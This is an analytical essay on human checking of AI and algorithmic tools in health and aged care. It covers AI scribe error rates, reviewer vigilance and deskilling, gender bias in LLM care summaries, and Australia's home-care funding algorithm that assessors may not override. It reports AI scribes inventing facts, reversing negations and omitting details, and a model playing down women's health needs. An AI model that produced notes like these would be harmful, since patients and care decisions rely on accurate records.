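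Time pressure is partly a business decision. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) describes online medical platforms where the company benefits when AI shortens each consultation, but individual physicians bear much of the legal and reputational risk. An aged-care provider that buys an AI tool to save nurses' time is similarly tempted to fill all the time saved on writing with other duties, which would leave none of it for checking. Researchers from Johns Hopkins and the University of Texas at Austin have warned that the way hospitals are introducing AI could worsen burnout and weaken error prevention, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Who is to blame for errors of medical AI?*.

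Reviewers also find it harder to stay alert as errors become rarer. Suppose a nurse reads 80 AI-drafted notes a night. If one in 20 has a serious error, she has four to find each night. If the developer improves the tool until only one in 1,000 does, she will see one about every 12 shifts, after reading hundreds of notes without a serious error. Her residents are much safer with the better tool, but she is probably less likely to catch the errors that remain.

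None of the remedies has been tested under those conditions. Half of the recommendations in Qazi and colleagues' trial contained planted errors, so a red light often meant a real problem. Serious errors are much less common in practice, so many red lights would be false alarms. Liu and Wu acknowledge that alert fatigue could weaken their prompts over time.

Routine use of AI could also erode the skills that checking requires. The main evidence is Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study in Poland, in which doctors' unaided adenoma detection fell by 6 points. The fall was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network. But Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced. Busier doctors might have missed more growths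 even if their skills were unchanged.

A newer and larger trial in Norway found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

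| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first period to the last in either group, so there was no clear sign that the doctors had lost skill or learned anything lasting from the AI. The trial can't rule out a small loss, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period. But a fall as large as the one in the Polish study looks unlikely in these doctors, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

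Trainees may even benefit from AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors trained with AI went on to do better on quality measures than those trained conventionally, though it covered only six doctors. The colonoscopy evidence therefore doesn't settle whether using AI erodes skill, though the worry is reasonable. Finding a polyp is also very different from deciding whether a resident with dementia is more confused than last week, so these studies can't show whether nurses would lose that skill if software wrote most of their assessments.

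Vicente and Matute found a different lasting effect. After they switched the AI off, people who had used it without a warning still misclassified 24% of the images it used to get wrong, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. People who had been warned misclassified 15%. The warning had done little while the AI was on, but it seems to have made people less likely to repeat its mistakes afterwards. A provider that withdraws a faulty tool may therefore need to retrain the staff who used it.

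### What a provider can measure

A signature doesn't show that the signer checked the draft. To find out whether staff are checking, a provider could start by measuring the time between opening a draft and approving it. Most people need nearly a minute to read 200 words, so a nurse who regularly approves notes of that length in five seconds isn't reading them. A longer time is weaker evidence that she read the note, because she may have left it open while she answered a call bell. A log of whether she played the original dictation or opened the resident's chart would show more about how she checked.

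The overall override rate is ambiguous, so a provider needs separate rates for right and wrong outputs. Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning overrode about 70% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses and between 6% and 9% of its correct ones. A provider could get similar figures by having a senior nurse assess a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's output or the first nurse's decision. The sample must include cases that nobody questioned, because any missed errors would be among them.

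If real errors are too rare for this to work quickly, a provider can plant some. Airport security services similarly project images of fake weapons onto baggage scans. A care provider might remove a symptom from a draft note, see whether the nurse notices, and restore the correct text before the note enters the record. Staff should know that the programme exists, and the software must reveal each planted error as soon as the nurse signs, so that nobody acts on it. Planted errors may also help reviewers stay alert by making mistakes less rare.

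If nurses caught 12 of 20 planted errors in a month, the catch rate would be 60%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. After a year at the same pace, with 144 of 240 caught, the range would narrow to about 54% to 66%. A home with 80 residents would struggle to run such a programme alone, so a chain of homes, an industry body or the developer would have to pool the results. The planted errors should resemble the tool's known mistakes, because staff who catch a misspelled drug name might still miss an omitted head injury.

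The most informative measure is how often AI changes a correct judgement into a wrong one. Suppose nurses record whether each resident needs head-injury checks before they see the software's rating, and clinicians later review 200 falls. They find that, after seeing the rating, nurses corrected 15 wrong decisions but changed six right ones to wrong. The tool helped overall, but the provider should look closely at the six. If all six were decisions to cancel checks, the provider could let the software add checks but not remove them. Sánchez similarly argues that researchers should measure clinicians' performance directly, with and without AI, because an accurate model doesn't guarantee that its users make better decisions.

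Staff cooperation will depend partly on how the provider uses the results. If managers use missed errors to discipline individual nurses, staff have a reason to keep each note open on the screen for longer and to avoid reporting problems. A low catch rate across a whole shift is more likely to result from the workload or the tool, which managers control. Some providers may prefer not to collect the results because they could become evidence in a negligence claim. But a provider that relies on human review as its main safeguard should be able to show that the review catches errors.

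## Is writing the clinical record part of the judgement?

Monash Health barred staff from using generative AI to summarise a patient's notes, while the Illinois legislature classed writing therapy notes as supporting work that AI may do. They could disagree because a clinical note records what people said and did, but writing one also involves deciding what matters.

*For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider health care, distinguishes transcribing a conversation from writing the clinical record. A transcript only has to match the words spoken. Turning it into a clinical record means choosing what is relevant and what is safe to leave out, which the review says requires judgement. An AI scribe makes this selection from a whole conversation, unlike the typists to whom doctors have long dictated letters. Those typists copy sentences the doctor has already composed,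 and nobody thinks they are practising medicine.

Wording can also involve judgement. Writing "no head injury" instead of "no head injury reported" rules out an injury that may have gone unreported. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared AI drafts with final notes and found that when clinicians replaced wording, they added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them. The clinicians apparently found many drafts too definite.

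The next shift then uses the note to decide who needs watching, auditors use it to judge the care, and a court may treat it as the main evidence of what staff did. Karina Peace, the aged-care consultant, told HelloCare that anyone suing a provider for poor care has "leverage if the documentation is incorrect".

### From speech to a signed note

The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) describes how a clinician should use an AI scribe. The clinician first obtains consent and makes sure the microphones can pick up everyone's voice. The software records and summarises the consultation. The clinician then checks the summary for bias, invented statements, missing information and "over-summarisation".

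An AI scribe converts the recorded speech into a transcript, then picks out the clinically relevant information and drafts a note (Health Professional Councils Authority, *Why AI scribes still need human oversight*, 2025). Errors can enter at every step. Most of the examples below come from two studies. Taylor, Jost and colleagues had physicians rate draft notes from their own visits in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), and Fox, Markham and colleagues audited three commercial scribes in *One note in three* (2026).

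| Step | How an error can enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Nobody says the important thing aloud, or noise hides it | A resident winces when a nurse moves her arm, but neither of them mentions it |
| Transcript | The software mishears a word or assigns it to the wrong speaker | "Medication" becomes "mediation"; a doctor's remark about a side effect becomes the patient's complaint |
| Selection | The software leaves out something important (omission) | The patient answers a question about allergies, but the note contains no answer |
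| Draft | The software adds something that didn't happen (invention) or reverses a statement (lost negation) | The note of a telephone call describes a physical examination; a patient with swollen knees "denies" swelling |
| Sign-off | The clinician doesn't notice the error | The nurse signs a note that leaves out the knock to the head |

The misheard word comes from the Commission, and the wrong speaker comes from a physician's account in Taylor and colleagues' study. Fox and colleagues reported the omission, the invention and the reversed statement, and they also found a new kind of error. When a doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, two of the scribes recorded the splint as treatment given.

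The finished note doesn't show where an error began. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that a missing fact may have been dropped by the model or may never have been in the recording. A better model would fix only the first problem. The second is likely to be common in dementia care, where staff learn a lot from a resident's face and movements.

### How often drafts are wrong

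In Taylor and colleagues' study at the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. They rated 356 of the drafts and found omissions in 18%, invented statements in 11.5%, and real statements that the software had wrongly included or attributed in 9.3%. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft included an instruction for the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan.

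These physicians were volunteers who typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit, so they may have missed details they had forgotten. They counted a missing detail as an omission if they would have included it themselves. The error rate therefore depends on each physician's judgement about what belongs in a note, which is good evidence that choosing what to record isn't a clerical task.

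Fox and colleagues used AI to look for errors in 565 notes that three scribes produced from 142 consultations, none involving a real patient. One model searched the notes for possible errors, and two models then tried to refute each of the 5,898 that seemed important. This left 618 findings, with at least one in 31.3% of the notes. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample.

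The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. The test itself partly caused some other errors, because the scribes had no patient records and often invented names and dates. Excluding invented names and dates, the error rate was 24.8%.

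The error rate also depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues told the same reviewing model to accept possible errors more readily, the share it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes counted as containing an error. A provider therefore can't compare two products by their vendors' own error rates and has to put both through the same test.

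Published rates also use different units. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Asgari and colleagues, who had links to a vendor, in which 50 doctors found invented statements in 1.47% of note sentences. If every sentence in a 30-sentence note carried that risk independently, the chance that the note contained at least one invention would be 1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰, or about 36%. Errors tend to cluster in the same notes, so the real share of notes affected would be lower.

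Maxim Topaz, who researches AI in nursing at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that omissions are harder to spot than fabrications because the rest of the note still reads coherently. A reviewer can find an invented statement by checking each sentence on the page, but to find an omission she has to remember the whole conversation or play it back.

### Drafts that nobody edits

Physicians in the Davis pilot left 143 of 960 drafts (14.9%) unedited. They changed a median of 9% of the words, but individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Nobody matched the unedited drafts with the error ratings, so it isn't known how many faulty notes went into the record unchanged. If unedited drafts had serious errors as often as the rated ones, about eight of the 143 would have contained one. The real number could be lower, since physicians had good reason to leave accurate drafts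 alone.

Clinicians who never edit AI drafts seem to be rare. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) sorted 207 clinicians by how much they changed the drafts and found only four who accepted them almost unaltered. Another 28 made very large changes, probably restructuring whole drafts. According to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, clinicians often correct names, medicine doses and details of tests, which are errors a reader can see on the page. A clinician can make several such corrections and still miss an omission, so edits alone don't show that a note was properly checked.

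The most useful figure would be the share of signed notes that still contain an error. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, told Federal Practitioner in 2026 that there was no current research on the edited notes that enter the chart.

Hospitals also use LLMs to draft replies to patients' online messages. In a 2024 study described in Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems*, reviewers judged 7% of AI-drafted replies unsafe if left unedited. A patient may act on a bad message at once, without another clinician seeing it. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians, and reports that mistakes can also use up the time a draft was meant to save.

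### How much time scribes save

AI scribes save some time, but much less in real clinics than early tests suggested. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports that primary care clinicians in a simulation spent 36.3% of each visit on documentation by hand and 11.2% with a scribe.

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 US physicians to use one of two AI scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or their usual methods for two months. Physicians with Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group, while those with DAX Copilot showed no significant change. Both scribe groups used their scribe in only about a third of visits. They reported a workload 32 to 40 points lower on a 400-point scale, although the Nabla group's reduction narrowly missed statistical significance. Physicians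 in both groups "occasionally" noticed clinically significant inaccuracies.

Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports on a smaller randomised trial of 66 practitioners, in which those using scribes saved about 22 minutes a day and were less exhausted. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports on the largest comparison, between more than 1,800 scribe users and 6,770 other clinicians at five US institutions. The scribe users spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation and saw one extra patient every two weeks, but they didn't spend significantly less time on records outside working hours.

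Clinicians may value AI scribes for reasons other than time. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, but the study had no comparison group. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review that pooled studies, rated the evidence on time saved as low certainty.

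The time saved leaves little room for more careful checking. A doctor who sees 16 patients a day and spends one extra minute checking each draft would use up the 16 minutes saved.

### Progress notes and handover in aged care

These trials took place mostly in clinics, where one person talks to the patient and signs the note. In a residential home, a care worker may write short progress notes on a dozen residents at the end of a shift, and many care workers write in a second language. The staff Peace described used ChatGPT to improve their own text, rather than a scribe to record a conversation.

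A chatbot can help a care worker who knows what happened but can't find the English words. But it might turn "she not want eat, very sleepy" into "resident declined her meal and was lethargic". "Declined" suggests a choice, and "lethargic" suggests illness. If the worker doesn't know the difference, she can't check the draft. A nurse could see how the chatbot had changed the wording if the home kept the worker's original note.

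The next shift may know a resident mainly from these notes. Software that summarises them for handover can leave out more facts, and it can't restore any that the notes already lack. If writing the notes and summarising them each kept 95% of the important facts, about 90% would reach the next shift. Fluent rewriting could also make every day sound alike and lose a sentence such as "she isn't talking as much as yesterday", which might be the most useful one for a nurse. None of the scribe studies measured these risks in a residential home.

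Australian privacy law may soon treat some record-writing as part of a decision. From December 2026, organisations must be open about automated processes that significantly affect people's rights, and HelloCare expects the requirement to cover AI-assisted progress notes that inform care planning.

### Care summaries that played down women's needs

A summary can contain no false statements and still make someone's needs look less serious. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested this with social workers' descriptions of 617 older people receiving care in London. Rickman made a second version of each description, changing only the person's gender ("Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith"), and had four models summarise both. Because the needs were identical, any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model.

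Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly than women's. It used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women, and "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women. Its summaries of one record gave "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" when the patient was a man and "subsequent health complications" when the patient was a woman. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any of the measures.

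The gap arose mostly because Gemma left out or softened details about women, not because it invented diagnoses. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had added a condition. A care manager who read "health complications" would therefore find nothing false to correct, but might put the woman lower on a waiting list.

Rickman didn't test whether managers would give women less care, and an in-person assessment should correct some of the false impression. The overall difference was also modest, with Gemma using about 5% more physical-health terms for men. Both models date from 2024, and the descriptions were no longer than 500 words, so newer models or full records could give different results. But a provider can run the same test before buying a tool, and Llama 3 shows that a model can pass it.

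### When a scribe becomes a medical device

In Australia, an AI scribe that only summarises a consultation is generally not a medical device. Experts told a Senate inquiry in 2024 that scribes therefore didn't need approval from the Therapeutic Goods Administration, as Dudley-Nicholson reported in *Why you can expect to see more Aussie doctors using AI*.

A scribe that starts to give advice may become a medical device, even if its developer didn't intend it to. The Australian Commission gives the example of a scribe that suggests a diagnosis or treatment the clinician never mentioned to the patient. If a patient complains of thirst and tiredness and the doctor orders a blood test, a note of the symptoms and the test is a summary. If the software adds "possible diabetes", which the doctor never said, it is giving something close to diagnostic advice. The doctor may be unable to tell whether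 the software has a new feature or has made the diagnosis up.

British health authorities set a lower threshold. Hospital + Healthcare's *AI scribes resource released amid heightened scrutiny* (2025) mentions that the NHS had classified AI scribes as medical devices. More precisely, under NHS England's 2025 guidance, simple transcription probably falls outside the definition, but summarising with generative AI probably falls inside it. The same scribe could therefore count as a medical device in Britain but not in Australia. The British approach fits the evidence better, because omissions arise when the scribe selects what goes into the note.

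Registering an AI scribe as a medical device is a limited safeguard. The NHS guidance called for at least Class I registration. This is the lowest-risk class, and manufacturers generally declare their own Class I products compliant. A hospital would still need to test the scribe on its own consultations.

### A ban compared with rushed human notes

Supporters of a ban can argue that writing a note makes the author think about the patient. A nurse who writes "unwitnessed fall" herself may be more likely to ask about a head injury than one who reads a finished paragraph. But human notes are often poor too. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* notes that existing intensive-care documentation is prone to error, particularly omissions. A care worker who writes up a dozen residents from memory at the end of a shift will forget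 things that a recording would have kept.

Three studies compared AI drafts with clinicians' notes: a Veterans Health Administration test described in UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, and *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*.

| Source | What it compared | Result |
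|---|---|---|
| UW Medicine | 11 scribes and 18 clinicians writing notes from recordings of five simulated visits | Human notes scored higher in all five cases |
| *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* | AI notes and notes by specialists working from the same recordings | Invented statements in 31% of AI notes and 20% of human notes |
| *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* | 18 pairs of notes from outpatient appointments | AI averaged 37.1 out of 40 and clinicians 34.6; AI was slightly less accurate but more thorough |

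The veterans' study found some very large gaps between human and AI notes, such as average scores of 43.8 and 20.3 out of 50 for a case of back pain. But the humans weren't writing in a busy clinic, so the study provides little evidence about rushed notes. The outpatient comparison is closer to ordinary practice, and AI did better there, but 18 pairs are too few to settle the question. Fox and colleagues report that the study with the 31% and 20% figures came from a vendor.

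All three studies used versions of the same rating scale, which can be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two raters used the scale to score 220 emergency department notes, and their scores correlated at only 0.07, which means almost no agreement. None of the three comparisons shows whether a scribe's draft, after a hurried clinician has edited it, is better than a note the same clinician would have written alone.

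The evidence doesn't justify banning scribes from every part of the record or treating notes as clerical work. A sensible rule would let software draft the account of what people said and leave conclusions, such as a diagnosis or risk rating, for the clinician to enter. Under this rule, the nurse in the invented case of the fall would have had to choose the risk rating herself, though she might still have chosen "low" because the draft left out the basin.

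## When staff cannot overrule the result: funding and coverage decisions for older people

Since November 1, 2025, software called the Integrated Assessment Tool has set the level of government funding for each older person assessed for home care in Australia. The assessor may not change that level, even if it seems clinically wrong. The only exceptions concern certain short-term programmes and residential care.

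*Aged care single assessment system*, from the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), describes the tool as a "rules-based algorithm". It does not generate text as an LLM does. It raises the same question as AI because a trained person sees the older person, but software decides what follows. It should be an easier case than AI, since anyone with the full formula can work out why it gave a particular result.

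### How answers become a funding level

An assessor questions the older person and enters the answers into the tool, adding clinical tests, such as a mobility index, where relevant. The software then assigns the person one of eight levels of Support at Home, the national home-care programme. People with greater needs get a higher level and a larger quarterly budget, as the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026) explains. A separate algorithm sets each person's priority, which affects how long they wait.

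The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the criteria for each level (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). The criteria depend mainly on two scores. The functional independence score goes up to 48, and a low score means the person can do little unaided. The needs met score goes up to 36, and a low score means many needs are unmet.

The software then checks for "significant compounding factors" in the answers about cognition, medicines, continence, mental health, frailty, social life and any family carer. These factors move the person up one level. People with a functional score of 42 or more, or of 35 to 41 with most needs met, get only a basic programme.

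| Functional independence score | Needs met score | Level without significant compounding factors | Level with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–41 | 0–30 | Basic programme | 1 |
| 30–34 | 30–36 | 1 | 2 |
| 30–34 | 0–29 | 2 | 3 |
| 25–29 | 28–36 | 3 | 4 |
| 25–29 | 0–27 | 4 | 5 |
| 0–24 | 29–36 | 5 | 6 |
| 0–24 | 23–28 | 6 | 7 |
| 0–24 | 0–22 | 7 | 8 |

Suppose a woman of 82 who lives alone scores 25 for function and 20 for needs met. She is at level 4 if she has no significant compounding factors and level 5 if she does, worth A$29,696 and A$39,697 a year respectively at the November 2025 rates in Mable's *What do Support at Home classifications mean?*. If her functional score were 24 and nothing else changed, she would go from level 4 to level 7, worth A$58,148, so a single point can nearly double her budget.

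The Rules put a woman who scores 25 in the same level as one who scores 29, and in a different level from one who scores 24. Any system of levels has boundaries, and a human assessor would also have to choose between levels, but an assessor with discretion could see that she is more like the woman who scores 24.

Her family also couldn't work out from the Rules whether she belongs at level 4 or level 5. The Rules list the compounding factors but not the equations that determine when they are significant. An official acknowledged this in an October 2025 email, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law. The official added that outside experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model".

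A person called an assessment delegate formally makes each decision but can't approve a different level for the same answers, so their approval does little to protect the older person from a bad result. Although this formally resembles human-confirmed execution (A2) on Liu and Liu's scale, the tool is in practice closer to A3, where software acts alone within limits that people set beforehand.

### How assessors lost the override

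The department ended the override by changing its instructions to staff. It rewrote its assessment manual and prepared talking points for calls to assessment organisations just before the new system began. Assessors could now depart from the tool's result only to recommend restorative care, end-of-life care, transition care or residential care. For ongoing care at home, they had to accept the level the tool gave. The department made no exception for First Nations people, though it told assessors to consider culturally appropriate tests.

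The software kept its override function, which prompted assessors for a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides and to raise any outside the guidance with the assessors' organisations through contract management. It promised a "supportive and educational approach" while everyone adjusted. Even so, an organisation that depends on a government contract has a strong reason to discourage overrides.

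The department argues that the Rules prescribe the level for each set of results, so a delegate has no legal authority to choose another. In *Senate Speech*, Senator Scarr (2026) objected that the rule cited in the user guide does not mention overriding. He sits on the committee that examined the Rules, and said nobody had suggested to it that guidelines would prevent overrides. The criteria do seem to leave no room for discretion, but a legislator could easily read a table of scores without realising that it would stop assessors from overriding the result.

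The department had earlier left open whether a person would still make the final decision. The released papers include a review by the consultancy Taylor Fry of data from a 2023 trial, which collected 22,002 assessments in three months. Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data could support a classification system running alongside human funding decisions. The review's scope did not include whether the system could perform well enough to replace the human decision-maker.

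In the trial, fewer than 3% of participants completed the depression scale or either of two incontinence scales, probably because few met the criteria for them. Very few completed the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors how important they were. The trial's 22,002 assessments therefore give less assurance about how well the tool works for people with dementia or depression, whose needs critics say it underestimates.

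### Complaints and reviews

An older person or their registered supporter has 28 days to ask the department to review a decision. According to figures in Aged Care Guide, reviewers varied or set aside 132 of the 224 decisions they ruled on (59%) and affirmed the other 92. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing.

That share is high, but it isn't the tool's error rate, because people ask for a review when they think something is wrong, and others may be too ill or tired to contest a bad result. The figures also don't separate mistakes in the assessor's answers from wrong results the tool produced from correct answers.

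HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) reports that a 91-year-old Melbourne man died during the ten-month wait that the algorithm had classed as acceptable. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. These cases can show that people are being harmed, but not how often.

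The tool is only one cause of delay. ANAO found that about 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment in October 2025, for 53.5 days on average, before the department restricted the override. The tool sets a person's position in the queue for care, but the government decides how many care places to fund. A more accurate tool could have moved the Melbourne man ahead of someone else without shortening the queue.

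### The department's case for consistency

The department's best argument for a fixed rule is fairness between people with similar needs. Assessors differ in experience and generosity, and an articulate daughter may persuade an assessor to raise her mother's level while a man with no family gets nothing extra. A fixed rule gives the mother and the man the same level if their answers are the same. It also protects assessors from pressure, because they can truthfully say that they don't choose the funding.

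Assessors still use clinical judgement under this system. They decide which tests to use, how to question someone who insists she is managing, and how to record what they see. The department says the algorithm turns those observations into funding consistently and accounts for function, unmet needs and complicating circumstances. It is also based on far more data than any one assessor has, since changes to it drew on more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25, in addition to the 2023 trial.

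Limited funds strengthen this argument. Moving 100 people from level 4 to level 5 would cost about A$1 million a year, enough to pay for roughly 34 people at level 4. If the total budget is fixed, an assessor who helps one client may lengthen the wait for someone she never meets.

Sam Rae, the aged care minister, gave a much higher estimate, saying that a bill to restore the override would cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and extend waits by around five months. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, called these claims unsubstantiated. Moving a person up one level costs slightly less than A$10,000 a year on average, so A$6 billion would pay for more than 600,000 people to move up one level for a year. Rae's estimate could be reasonable if it covers many years or includes other costs, but the government would need to publish the calculation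 to show this.

### The case for discretion

Consistency is only valuable if the shared rule is good. A tool can consistently underestimate the needs of everyone with a particular illness. Aged Care Insite published an argument that each of the tool's 11 validated tests has its own error rate, and that these errors compound when the software combines the results. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so they don't always compound. But near a boundary between budget levels, a one-point error is enough to change a person's budget by thousands of dollars.

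According to the same article, no studies have examined how well integrated assessments predict which services people go on to use or what happens to them. Without that evidence, nobody can say whether level 4 is enough for the woman who scores 25. The 200,000 assessments can show how needs vary among older people, but not whether the resulting care was adequate.

Assessors can also know things that a questionnaire captures poorly. Someone with motor neurone disease may be fairly independent on the day of the visit and unable to use their hands a few months later. A clinician who knows the disease would plan for that decline, whereas a score mainly reflects what the person can do now. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) argues that the algorithm itself is the central problem and that an inquiry limited to complaints would miss it.

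Overrides would also help the department improve the tool. If assessors kept raising the level for people with motor neurone disease and gave similar reasons, officials would know which rule to examine. The department says it monitors results and welcomes feedback, but a general complaint is less useful than a record of the level a clinician would have chosen for a particular person.

Discretion would bring back some of the inconsistency the department wants to remove. The department could limit this by requiring a written reason for each override, having a second clinician review a sample of overrides, and publishing override rates for each assessment organisation. These checks would cost money, but far less than reviewing every assessment. They would also show whether a few generous organisations caused most of the extra spending.

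Much of the dispute is about money, though supporters of both views tend to argue about accuracy. Upturn's *Calculated Need* examines the algorithms that US states use to allocate home care under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. It argues that these tools serve each state's policy and budget goals instead of measuring need objectively, and that states make a political question look technical. This is partly true in Australia as well. A clinician can help judge how disabled someone is, but only a government can decide that a person who scores 25 gets half as much funding as one who scores 24. The government would still have to make that choice if the override were restored, because human assessors would also have to work within a budget.

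### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an inquiry into the tool in April 2026. The Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners welcomed the inquiry and called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026).

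In findings published on October 26, 2026, the Ombudsman concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the tool's decisions. The Ombudsman also found that public information did not adequately explain how answers lead to results, and said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more open. This conflicts with the official's email of a year earlier, but both descriptions can be accurate, because a formula that experts could check is still a black box to people who can't see all of it.

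The department had published information about the classification algorithm on October 6, less than three weeks before the report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether the information would let independent experts recalculate people's results. Recalculation is a good test of openness because, if an independent analyst can enter the woman's answers and get the same level as the department, her family can at least find out which answer determined her level.

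The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the royal commission into Robodebt, an earlier government scheme that unlawfully claimed debts from welfare recipients using automated calculations. The first was that people affected by automated decisions should get a plain explanation and a way to have the decision reviewed, and that the government should publish the rules and algorithms behind it. The second was that a dedicated body should monitor and audit such decisions.

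Aged Care Guide reports that Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, has compared the new system to Robodebt. The comparison is fair in that staff can't correct a computer's result. It is weaker on legality, because the Robodebt calculations had no proper legal basis, while the Aged Care Rules set out the criteria for each funding level.

The Ombudsman's report is strong evidence of poor administration, but it can't show whether the tool is less accurate than assessors. The investigation did not test whether the tool's clinical results were correct or establish how often they were wrong.

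Aged Care Guide says a Senate hearing revealed that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its introduction, while the department cites 22,000 live trials. The department trialled the tool's questions in 2023, but according to the Ombudsman, its trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. A trial of the final system would have compared its funding levels with those chosen by experienced assessors, then followed people to see whether their care was enough.

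### Attempts to restore human discretion

On July 2, 2026, the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, with only the governing Labor party opposed. The Coalition, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock had sponsored it. Under the bill, a qualified assessor could overturn a result if the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority. Assessors could not use this power to lower a result, according to Aged Care Insite. That limit would protect frail people from cuts by an assessor, but it also means overrides could only add to the cost.

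The bill must pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority, to become law. On August 18, the Senate went further and agreed to a non-binding motion asking the government to abolish the tool and replace it with a tested system designed with clinical experts. The motion's text is in the Australian Greens' *Labor humiliation* (2026).

The government has made smaller changes. Assessment delegates can now return a completed assessment if they find errors in it, according to Egan. On the day the bill passed, Rae promised a further route for the "small number of people" whose needs the tool doesn't capture well. A delegate would escalate such a case to the System Governor, the head of the department, who could use discretion. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to start in January 2027.

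| Route | Who decides | What it could change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return for correction | Delegate sends the assessment back to the assessor | Errors in the assessment | In use |
| Review on request | The department | The decision, if the older person or registered supporter asks within 28 days | In use |
| Escalation | System Governor | Results in exceptional circumstances | Expected in January 2027 |
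| Senate bill | Qualified assessor | Needs or priority that the tool underestimated | Passed by the Senate only |
| Ombudsman's recommendation | Assessment delegate | Results that are clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests | "Noted" by the department |

Escalation would help only if delegates knew when to use it and the department answered quickly. A person with three months of good function left can't wait four months for an exceptional decision. Escalation would also leave discretion with the department that designed the rules and manages the budget, whereas the Ombudsman would give it to the delegate handling the case.

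In an interim report in November 2026, a Senate committee called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the tool. According to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026), the committee found that flawed scoring causes severe delays and drives up costs. That claim is stronger than the Ombudsman's and would need evidence separating the tool's effect from the shortage of places. An independent review of the funding and priority mechanisms could supply some of that evidence. The government has said it will publish the review's report and table it in Parliament in the first half of 2027.

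### Who is accountable for the result

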